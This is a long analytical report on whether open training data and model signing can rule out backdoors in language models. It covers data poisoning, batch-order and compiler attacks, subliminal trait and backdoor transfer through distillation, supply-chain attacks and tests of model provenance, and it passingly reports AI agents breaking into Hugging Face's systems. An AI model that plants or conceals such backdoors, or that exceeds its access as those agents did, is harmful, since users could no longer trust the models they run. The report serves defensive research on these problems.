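Even if a developer honestly publishes the full dataset, readers can miss poisoned documents because there is so much to read. Ten trillion tokens are about 7.5 trillion words, which would take one person about 57,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. Random sampling doesn't help much either. 250 documents can be enough for a crude backdoor. If a dataset of 5 billion documents contained that many poisoned ones, a reader would have to sample about 60 million documents for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one, and would then have to recognise it.

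Software can scan training data faster than people can, but someone has to specify what to look for. It can easily find gibberish or a known piece of malware. It would have more trouble finding a few hundred code samples in which an ordinary comment precedes an ordinary security mistake, because public code is full of both.

A determined reader might find this poison, because it is in the dataset. But an attacker can also use only harmless data and choose its order. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, security researchers recall having earlier subverted a model this way. Training adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, by the average of the changes that each example would produce alone. In a model with just two weights, a poisoned example might change them by (1, 1). If one clean example would change them by (2, 0) and another by (0,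 2), a batch of those two would also change them by (1, 1).

A real model has billions of weights, so the attacker can only approximate the change they want, but they have an enormous number of possible batches to choose from. Later batches may undo the effect, so the attacker has a reason to put the chosen ones near the end. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated the attack on a large language model, so it is unclear how practical it would be at that scale. The attack does show that the set of training documents doesn't determine the weights. A reader would need the training transcript, meaning the data in order, the settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints. Even a shuffled order isn't safe if the developer could try many random seeds and keep the one they liked.

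Before a model runs on a particular chip, a compiler often translates it into instructions for that chip. The same researchers' main result is that a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor during this later step. The compiler has to recognise what sort of model it is translating, such as an image or text model, and add a trigger mechanism that works in any model of that sort. The training data and the weight file are both clean, and the backdoor exists only in the compiled program. This is Thompson's attack with a model in place of the Unix login program. It threatens people who download a ready-compiled model or use a compiler that has been tampered with, however much they know about the training data.

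Someone can also edit the weights after training, as the programmer behind BadSeek did, and the user then has a different model from the one trained on the original dataset. Weights are routinely changed after training. For example, mySociety ran OLMo-2 on a laptop to process survey responses that contained personal information. It downloaded a quantized file, in which the weights are rounded, so that the model would fit in the graphics chip's memory. The file came from Ai2's own page, so there is no particular reason to suspect it. But the published data accounts for the full-precision weights, and an attacker can build a model that misbehaves only after rounding.

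A defender of the premise could reasonably answer most of these objections by counting the order of the training data as part of what must be known, and by making a trusted source responsible for the compiler and any later edits. Subliminal learning is harder to answer. Even if the dataset is complete and nobody has tampered with the order, the tools or the weights, the model can acquire behaviour that no reader of the data would predict.

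### How a trait passes through unrelated data

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up traits of its teacher that the text never mentions. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the five-step experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

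1. The researchers turn a model into a teacher by giving it a system prompt such as "You love owls."
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and collect 30,000 answers.
3. A filter discards answers that contain anything other than correctly formatted numbers. The researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on those answers, without the prompt about owls. This copy is the student.
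5. They ask the student about its favourite animal. They compare its answers with those of a control student, which learned from numbers generated without any such prompt.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports the original effect as a 48-percentage-point increase in how often students of an owl-loving teacher chose owls, compared with the model before training. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned teachers to be broadly misaligned, meaning they behaved badly across many subjects. Their students became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

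The reproduction confirmed the effect, but its strength varied with the model and the teacher's preference. When the teacher's prompt favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. Gemma, from Google, showed a smaller effect, and Ministral, from the French company Mistral, showed almost none. With some animals, including elephants and dogs, Qwen students named the animal less often than the control did.

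Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists generated by a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary number lists. It scored 53 percent on AUROC, where guessing scores 50. This is the most important result for someone inspecting a dataset, because a person reading the lists could not tell them apart, though a more powerful classifier might do better than the simple one.

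### Why any text from the teacher can carry the trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this, and a simplified version is short. Let w be the weights that the student starts from, and w + d the teacher's weights, where d is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. For some input, the student's output is f(w). If g is the gradient, which shows how the output responds to each weight, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g·d. One step of training the student to match the teacher changes the student's weights by

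η(g·d)g,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by d. The result is η(g·d)², which is never negative. The step therefore never leads away from the teacher, whatever the input was about.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the trait, because moving slightly towards the teacher can have other effects. It also assumes that both models started from the same weights. In the owl experiment, the teacher differs from the student only in its prompt, so the theorem applies only loosely. Some researchers think the prompt acts like a constant push on the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to reproduce this push through its weights.

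The trait does leave some traces in the data. According to one line of research, the signal lies mostly in "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different preferences would have continued a list differently. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether the frequency of each number was enough to pass on the trait. They generated new lists by drawing each number independently at random, using only the frequencies of the first numbers in a biased teacher's answers. These lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in the small Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. An examiner could count numbers too, but would need to know how often an unbiased version of the same model would have picked each one.

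### Text that contradicts the trait, and hidden backdoors

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary English in March 2026, because developers don't train useful assistants on random numbers. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. They prompted the teacher to love a particular animal, then had it rephrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the team kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They also removed paraphrases that contained words related to the animal.

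Training on 10,000 of these paraphrases made the student choose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a control student did. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and less than 3 points for elephants and wolves. The result for owls was not statistically significant.

The team then had the teachers rephrase insults. A dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that called dolphins vicious or ugly, and its student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often, though a reader of that dataset would expect the opposite. The study covers one small model and harmless preferences, and only two of the five animals showed a strong effect. The researchers also had no human readers check the paraphrases, so the text may contain a faint hint of the preference. But it is hard to see what a content filter could have removed, since the paraphrases kept the meaning of the originals.

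A favourite animal is also much simpler than a backdoor, which combines a behaviour with a condition. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, and had it generate number lists. The student's training data contained neither names nor French, but the student answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names.

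This student was trained on information that a published text dataset would not contain: the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens at each position, as well as the token it picked. The team also transferred the backdoor through text alone, but used 4.5 million lists from a teacher whose internal values they had altered directly. Attackers have easier ways to plant a backdoor, but the method shows that searching a student's complete training text for the trigger can find nothing even when the student has a backdoor.

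### Whether the effect is an artefact of LoRA

In June 2026 a group at the University of Chicago argued that subliminal learning was mostly a side effect of one fine-tuning method. The method, LoRA, saves memory by leaving each large table of weights W₀ unchanged and learning two thin tables, B and A, whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The number α scales the change. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and it limits how complex the change can be. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 65,500.

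*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. A Qwen student trained by a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned them in 1 percent of answers at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 22 percent at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. If that held generally, developers could avoid subliminal learning by not using LoRA, and people inspecting a dataset could worry about it less.

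Later work contradicts the claim about LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, or step size, at every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with only 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

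Other teams have seen the effect without LoRA. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) produced it under full fine-tuning by adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations instead of using a prompt. Tang and colleagues saw it without LoRA in a small Pythia model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports some effect under full fine-tuning in a model that handles both images and text, and nearly the same gain at LoRA rank 256 as at rank 8.

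Another of the Chicago group's findings has held up better. The wolf preference showed up mainly when the student was tested with the same system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in 12.9 percent of answers, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 percent. Feng and colleagues kept the prompt the same throughout, so their experiments don't count against this finding. A trait that appears only under one prompt is less of a threat to users who write their own, but testers can miss it more easily.

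The same 25,800 lists produced a student model with either a very strong preference for cats or almost none, depending on a training setting. Someone with the complete dataset but not the training settings could not have predicted which student would result. Feng and colleagues conclude that anyone auditing synthetic data should consider how the developer will use it.

### Whether anyone can find the responsible examples

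If people can't spot the harmful examples by reading them, perhaps a calculation can. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour. One common estimate is

influence(z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q),

where z is a training example and q is an example of the behaviour, such as the answer "dog" to a question about favourite animals. Each ∇L shows how the weights would have to change to fit that example better. If the two changes point the same way, training on z made the behaviour more likely. The matrix H corrects for the fact that some changes to the weights affect the model more than others. Computing H exactly is impractical for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it.

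*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three attribution methods on Llama, Qwen and OLMo models trained on number lists from biased teachers. The best method worked well for a Qwen model with a preference for dogs. The 30 percent of lists with the highest scores were enough to produce the full effect, and a student trained only on low-scoring lists named dogs less often than the original model did. The same method worked much less well on the same model for elephants. The team found no consistent explanation for such differences.

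Masking individual numbers worked better than removing whole lists, probably because the signal is in a few tokens spread over many lists. On the OLMo model, ranking whole lists was nearly useless except for the dog preference. That is discouraging because OLMo is fully open, and this kind of tracing ought to be most useful on such models. Masking divergence tokens was the most reliable method overall, but identifying them requires other versions of the teacher with different preferences. All these methods also require the examiner to know which behaviour to look for.

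Rewriting the data doesn't reliably remove the signal either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in many configurations, the student model still acquired the trait from a biased dataset whose prompts had been paraphrased.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) report another promising result in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, where they look for a trait without knowing what it is. They use one teacher to generate datasets for several tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each dataset, and record how the weights change. The copies learn different skills, but the teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way every time.

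They pick out the trait by dividing the average change in each direction by that change's variance across the datasets. Suppose a skill changes the weights by 5 on average with a variance of 4, and the trait changes them by 1 with a variance of 0.01. The skill then scores 1.25 and the trait scores 100. Exaggerating the highest-scoring change makes the model bring up the trait in unrelated conversations, so a person can see what it is. The method recovered animal preferences in a Qwen model and could remove them with almost no loss of performance.

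The calculation always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so someone has to interpret the result. It fails if the trait is necessary for the tasks or if the datasets carry it unevenly. It also needs several datasets known to come from the same teacher, so someone with an unlabelled mixture of web text and outputs from various models couldn't use it, even if they had all the training data.

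### Data written by other models

Subliminal learning means that knowing a text isn't always enough to know what it will teach. If a model wrote the text, a reader also has to know about that model. For example, the training data of the student with the French backdoor contained nothing suspicious, but Dubiński and colleagues had trained its teacher on examples full of women's names followed by French answers. To rule out such a backdoor, a reader would have to examine the teacher's data as well. If the teacher had learned partly from another model's text, that model's data would matter too.

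Even a fully open model can depend indirectly on secret training data. The fine-tuning data that Ai2 published for OLMo 2 includes text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anyone can read that text, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine the data GPT-4o was trained on.

How much this matters depends on how closely the two models are related. In the original study, preferences didn't transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues looked for weaker transfer by training thousands of small students and counting those with a stronger preference than every control student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students passed this test, and the median gain among those was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19 percent passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer also occurred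 between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs, with 14 percent of students passing and a median gain of 2.5 points.

Models with different origins can influence each other, but usually only a little. Researchers have seen stronger transfer between model families when the teacher answers ordinary questions in prose. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up studies attribute this to subtle hints in the wording, which human readers and other models can often spot. The largest risk that readers can't see probably comes from a developer's own earlier models, since a company that generates training data with one version may well train the next version from the same base.

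In principle, tracing the training data back ends at a model that learned only from human writing. But the web now contains a great deal of unlabelled text from models, so nobody could trace all of it. Traits may fade as they pass from one model to the next. If each generation kept half the strength of a trait, about 3 percent would remain after five generations. That rate is invented for illustration, and Gisler and colleagues regard the real one as an open question.

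One suggestion is that developers record which model generated which data and test that model directly for unwanted traits. For this purpose, the name of the generating model can be more useful than the text it generated. The EU's template calls for some of these names, so in this respect a reader can learn more from a short public summary than from a complete dataset without labels.

When part of the training data comes from a model whose own training is secret, users have to trust that model's developer or test the model in some other way, even though known training data was supposed to give them something firmer than a developer's reputation. The fourth premise's demand for known data then leads back to its demand for a trusted source, and users may have to trust several.

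### What published data is still good for

Supporters of fully open models can reply that they never expected one person to read everything. Publishing the data lets many people look for different things, and lets them trace an error once they have seen it. Ai2 has built a tool for this called OLMoTrace. It searches trillions of tokens of training text for long passages that appear word for word in an OLMo model's answer, and shows the documents that contain them. If the model gives a wrong date, a user may find a web page with the same mistake.

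Having the dataset could also make backdoor scanners more useful. An examiner could look up each candidate trigger from Microsoft's scanner and see how often it occurs and what follows it. A string that appears in 250 documents, always before the same odd behaviour, would be strong evidence of poisoning and might reveal who planted it.

Tracing works best when the behaviour resembles the text that caused it. A match shows that a passage was in the training data, but not that it produced the answer. If someone asked a student of the owl-loving teacher for its favourite animal and traced the reply, the tool would find pages about owls. It would miss the number lists that caused the preference, because they share no words with the answer. Tracing insecure code that is a side effect of political fine-tuning would likewise miss the political text.

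Openness also helps people who never use the open model. Much of the evidence against relying on data alone comes from fully open models. Tang and colleagues could separate the effects of starting weights, data order and dataset only because other researchers had published families of models that differ in exactly these respects. Their findings on Pythia and OLMo are useful to anyone judging a model whose developer publishes nothing.

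Tang and colleagues also found an error in one of those families, PolyPythia. Some of its models were supposed to have different random starting weights but did not, and the team had to train two replacements. Outsiders could catch the error, which was apparently accidental, because the models and their description were both public. Anyone who had relied on the description without checking the models would have been misled.

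## Checking who published a model file

The fourth premise also requires a trusted source. Before users can rely on a publisher's reputation, they need to know that their file is the one the publisher released. Cryptography can establish this for an original download, but many people run copies that someone else has converted, and they can usually check much less about those.

### Hashes, signatures and public logs

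A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Two people can therefore confirm that they have the same 250-gigabyte model by comparing hashes.

A hash posted next to a download doesn't prove who published the file, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash too. If the publisher signs the hash with a secret key, users can detect a replacement by checking the signature with the matching public key.

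A language model is usually a folder containing several weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer. If a publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files that don't belong together (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, 2025). The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has published the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, which uses one signature for the whole folder. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group CoSAI, covers the signing procedure.

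1. A program calculates the hash of every file in the folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest, using a standard layout so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest. The program saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. The user's program checks the signature, recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If any hash differs, it rejects the model.

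In a test, Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models and then deleted its configuration file. Verification failed even though the weights had not changed.

Users also need to know whose public key they have. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets a publisher log in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account, and issues a certificate that links the account to a key. The certificate expires soon after the publisher has signed the model, so a thief who finds the key later can't use it. Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log from which no one can delete entries.

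A company can watch this log for signatures made in its name. If a rogue employee releases a model as if the company had signed it, the log exposes the signature, but only if someone at the company is looking. The log doesn't prevent the release, although Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents this monitoring as a way to stop it.

### How many publishers sign, and how many users check

Nvidia has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. The security company HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, says Google's model site Kaggle is adopting it too.

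Signing has been much rarer on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 percent. That count is older than OMS and covers a different kind of signature, so it is only a rough guide to current practice. But *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, a later article by Verma and Patel from the security company Trend Micro, also describes models as rarely signed. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys at the time, so outsiders had to rely on the site to verify signatures.

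Signing doesn't protect users who never check the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that organisations deploying models still have to set up this check themselves. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model is therefore true only for users who verify their downloads. The risk is realistic. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and an intruder with enough access could replace a model file.

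Another problem is that some publishers sign only the weights, and people often add or edit the chat template afterwards. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through such unsigned files. Signing the whole folder and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open model sites rarely do this.

### Similar names and abandoned accounts

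In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The company uploaded the altered model, which it called PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 also relied on a familiar name.

A signature would not necessarily have helped someone who misread the name, because the owner of the "EleuterAI" account could have signed the model under that name. Users of Sigstore's checking program have to enter the identity that should have signed the model, and they have to get it from somewhere other than the page they are checking, such as the developer's own website.

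An attacker can sometimes take over the original publisher's name. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that another person could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. Software that fetched a model by its old name would then download whatever the new owner had uploaded. The team used this to run its own code in model services operated by Google and Microsoft.

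Signatures work better against this attack, because the new owner of the name doesn't have the old owner's key. Even without a signature, users who recorded the hash of the version they tested will notice if a later download is different.

### A signed original and a converted copy

Suppose a developer signs a model and a volunteer quantizes it to fit on a laptop. The volunteer uploads the result as a GGUF file, the format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. A user downloads the file and wants to know whether it comes from the developer's model.

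The developer's signature can't verify a model file that a volunteer has quantized, because quantization changes the weights and the new file doesn't match any hash in the developer's manifest. The volunteer can sign the new file, but a dishonest volunteer could also sign a backdoored one.

| Step | Available check | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uploads the original | The developer's signature | These are the files the developer signed |
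| The volunteer quantizes it | Repeating the conversion and comparing the results | The new file is a faithful conversion of the original |
| The user downloads the new file | The volunteer's signature, if there is one | This is the file the volunteer signed |

For ordinary software, independent volunteers already do the check in the middle row by rebuilding programs from source code. More than 96 percent of the packages in a version of Debian, a Linux operating system, gave identical results in such tests. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) investigated whether people could do the same for quantized models. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, two had no weight file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion.

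The result was partly because the test was strict. Liu and Tsai required a record of the computer and compiler settings used for the conversion, and the GGUF format has no place to store one. The original weights and calibration data appeared to be available for up to 148 of the 198 repositories.

The researchers tried to repeat the conversions of eight files from four repositories, all by the same publisher. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one file exactly. After they filled in the missing details, seven of the eight matched on an x86 processor, the type in most desktop computers.

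One missing detail was how precisely the publisher had stored each table of weights. A format's name may suggest four bits per weight, but publishers often keep some tables at higher precision. The other missing detail was how the compiler handles calculations of the form a × b + c. Some programs round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 with two roundings and 0.0088 with one.

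Such small differences in rounding can change the scale that quantization picks for a block of weights, because it tries several and keeps the one with the least error. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the compiler setting changed 0.22 percent of the stored weights. Forcing the program to round twice gave identical files on both types of computer tested, with no measurable loss of quality.

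The volunteer also has to publish the importance matrix, a table of how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text, the values typically differed by about 0.0055 percent, which was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights.

Only an exact match with a user's own conversion rules out tampering through small changes to a file's weights. Liu and Tsai altered only the weights for a single token in a Qwen model, by amounts too small for their statistical tests to flag, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

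Even an exact match doesn't show that the original is safe. If the developer has planted a backdoor that compression activates, an honest volunteer who compresses the model will activate it, and everyone who repeats the conversion will get the same backdoored file.

Users who don't want to rely on a volunteer can download the signed original and convert it themselves. They don't need to match anyone's settings, because they aren't comparing the result with a published file. The main drawback is the larger download. If nobody signed the original, comparing the weights may still show which model a copy came from.

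### Code in the file and behaviour in the weights

A valid signature doesn't make a file safe to open. A file in the Pickle format contains instructions for rebuilding a program's data, and loading the file runs them. These instructions can call other functions, including ones that run commands, so an attacker can use them to take remote control of the computer before the model receives a prompt.

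Verma and Patel cite a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or at most 0.04 percent. Automatic scanners catch some of these files, but F5 Labs warns in a Help Net Security article that users shouldn't treat a site's scans as a guarantee of safety.

Converting a Pickle file to Safetensors removes this danger, because the new file doesn't contain the executable instructions. Whoever converts it has to load the Pickle file first, and should do so on an isolated machine. CoSAI notes that an organisation can also refuse all Pickle files, even ones with a valid signature.

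But a backdoor in the weights survives the conversion, because the weights stay the same. It acts through the model's output, not when the file loads. The two risks aren't always easy to tell apart. EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration, showed that ordinary malware can be hidden in the least significant digits of a model's weights with little effect on the model's performance. The malware does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, so a user who loads only the weights is safe from it.

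Models also come with software that a signature on the weights doesn't cover. Verma and Patel describe how an attacker could package a harmless model with a startup script that steals passwords. In 2022 an attacker uploaded a fake version of a component used by PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, that sent out data from the machines that installed it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) also criticizes current checks for covering the model file but not the libraries and drivers needed to run it.

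### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so that companies can work out which of their products are affected by a flaw in one of them. A bill of materials for a model can list its datasets, the earlier model it came from and the software used to train it. If researchers discovered that a public dataset contained poisoned data, these lists would help users find the models trained on it.

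The list doesn't show how the developer made the model, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out. Two developers could start from the same model and dataset but use different training settings, and those settings can determine whether a student model picks up its teacher's hidden preferences. Verma and Patel propose a fuller record that also includes hashes of the weights, the fine-tuning history and the results of tests for hidden triggers.

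Even a detailed record can leave things out. CoSAI wants publishers to sign the manifest of a model's files, along with claims about how they made the model and how it performs. Users can check the manifest by recalculating the hashes, and they can repeat a performance test if they have the test data. But if a publisher claims to have trained on a particular dataset, a signature proves only that the publisher made the claim. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is to trust the publisher less in future, but someone first has to discover that the claim was false.

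Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) suggests that buyers ask for a bill of materials and combine it with technical checks. This is sensible because an examiner can test a specific claim. For example, if a publisher names the earlier model it started from, an examiner can compare the two sets of weights.

### Statements signed by a processor

Hardware attestation can replace some of these claims with stronger evidence. Some processors have a protected area for running programs and contain a secret signing key. Before a program runs there, the processor calculates the program's hash. The program then processes its input and reports the hashes of the input and output. The processor signs a statement containing all three hashes, and anyone can check the signature using a certificate from the chip maker.

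In the quantized model example, the volunteer could run the conversion in such a processor. The signed statement would link the hash of the developer's original to the hash of the quantized file, and the user could compare the first hash with the developer's manifest. Liu and Tsai recommend attestation mainly for conversions that nobody can repeat exactly, which may include some methods that run on graphics processors.

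The user then has to trust both the chip maker, which vouches for the signing key, and the conversion program. The statement identifies the program by its hash but doesn't show that the program works correctly, so a program with a hidden instruction to add a backdoor would still receive a valid statement. Someone therefore has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash.

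The volunteer also owns the computer, and protected processors are weakest against people who can open it. TEE.fail, an attack presented in 2025, used inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from up-to-date processors. Someone with such a key could sign false statements. Attestation is therefore more convincing when the machine belongs to a company with no interest in deceiving the user.

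### Custody and good conduct

Help Net Security quotes Microsoft and Nvidia's October 2026 guidance on why to check provenance before behaviour: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". This is a good argument for checking signatures first, because test results apply only to the model tested. For example, HiddenLayer's search for backdoors in DeepSeek-R1 is useful to people whose copy has the same hash as the one HiddenLayer examined, but much less useful to people with an altered version.

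Conversely, knowing exactly what a file is doesn't establish how it behaves. The guidance allows for this by recommending filters, access limits and human oversight after deployment, and by advising companies to watch for new variants and for changes to the sites that distribute them.

A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved these files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show what happened before signing. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. Even a signature made then wouldn't reveal that an attacker had altered the training data.

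Signing makes publishers easier to hold to account. If someone later finds a backdoor, the publisher can't plausibly claim that a stranger added it after release. The same signature could prove that the producer released the faulty model, so CoSAI seems wrong to say that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence.

An honest publisher can also sign a model without knowing that an outsider has poisoned its training data, or that the other company's model it fine-tuned already had a backdoor. The signature check will still pass, because the file is exactly the one the publisher meant to release. A trusted source can rule out planted behaviour only if it is honest and certain that nobody has deceived it, and a publisher can't be certain of that if it can't read all its training data or reliably scan its own weights.

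## Testing whether one model was made from another

A publisher can take another company's model, train it a little further, rename it and sign the result. The signature will be valid even if the publisher claims to have trained the model from scratch. To check that claim, an examiner has to look for traces of an earlier model in the suspect model's weights or in the text it produces.

### What counts as derivation

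One model is derived from another if its weights began as the other model's weights. The developer may have fine-tuned them, averaged them with the weights of a second model (merging), or compressed them. A developer can also enlarge a model by copying parts of it several times and training the copies to specialise (upcycling).

Two models can share an architecture without being related. The architecture fixes the size and arrangement of the tables of weights, but the numbers in them depend on the random values training starts from and on everything that happens afterwards. For example, EleutherAI trained its Pythia models in pairs that share an architecture. One model in each pair was trained on the same text as the other with duplicates removed, but neither was made from the other's weights.

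A model trained on another model's outputs is not derived from it either, because its weights come from somewhere else, even though its behaviour moves towards the other model's. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) includes an example in its collection of 56 public models. One model has both DeepSeek and Qwen in its name because its developer trained it on text from a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. The trained model's weights came from Mistral, so the collection lists it as a descendant of Mistral's model.

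Users may care both whether a model was derived from another's weights and whether it was trained to imitate another model. A backdoor in the original weights can survive in every model derived from them, and licences usually cover copies of weights. Imitation can pass on a teacher's habits, though subliminal learning is weak between models with different starting weights.

### Why similar output is weak evidence

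An obvious test is to give two models the same prompts and see how often they agree. Nikolic and colleagues published a test of this kind, which counts how often two models choose the same next token and compares the result with the agreement between models known to be unrelated. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried it on Pythia-1.4B in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*.

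Pythia-1.4B had a similarity score of 0.771 with one of its fine-tuned versions, but 0.798 with a twin trained independently on nearly the same text. The test calculated that unrelated models would score as high as the twins about once in 100,000 cases. This figure was wrong because it was based on models trained on different text. Similarity can therefore come from shared data as well as shared weights.

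### A test based on the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the order of the training examples, which independent developers don't share because they normally shuffle their data at random. Models memorise recent examples slightly better than early ones, so a derived model should assign slightly higher probability to the original's later training examples than to its earlier ones. The researchers call this palimpsestic memorisation, after parchments on which older writing shows through the new.

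The test's null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the original's training run. If that is true, the suspect model contains no information about how the original's developer shuffled the data. Even a developer who trained on the same documents would have used a different order.

1. The examiner takes a random sample of the original's training examples and notes when each one appeared in the run.
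2. The examiner calculates how probable the suspect model considers the text of each example.
3. To allow for some texts being easier to predict than others, the examiner divides each probability by the one that an unrelated reference model gives.
4. The examiner ranks the examples by this ratio and by their position in the run, and measures how well the two rankings match.

The measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

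ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of examples and dᵢ is the difference between example i's two ranks. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

The shuffle makes the p-value valid. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true. With four examples there are 24 possible orders, all equally likely under the null hypothesis, so the chance of a perfect match is 1/24, or about 4 percent. The same reasoning works for any number of examples and any collection of text, and it doesn't require an estimate of how similar unrelated models usually are.

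Real correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. For large samples and weak correlations, the strength of the evidence in standard deviations is roughly ρ√n, where ρ is the correlation and n is the number of examples. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 examples give a value of 1, which chance alone would exceed about 16 percent of the time. A million examples give a value of 10, which chance would exceed less than once in 10²² tries.

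The test's result depends heavily on the reference model. The team used 20 million tokens of text to compare one Pythia model with its own training order. Without a reference model, the p-value was 0.21, which is no evidence. With Llama 3 as the reference it was 0.008, and with the model's independently trained twin it was 8 × 10⁻²⁰. Few models have such a twin, so an examiner would often need more text or have to accept weaker evidence.

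### What the test found

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models that others had made from Pythia. For 25 of them, the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower with at least one version of the training order. The other four were all of the smallest size tested. For three of those, the test found no strong evidence of their origin, but these models had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with their average loss rising from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. Their developers probably weren't trying to hide where the models came from, but the result suggests that erasing the evidence by further training can ruin the model.

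For 12 models from the OLMo family, every p-value was below 10⁻⁴. Six models that had not been trained in either of the two Pythia orders all gave p-values above 0.1, as unrelated models usually should.

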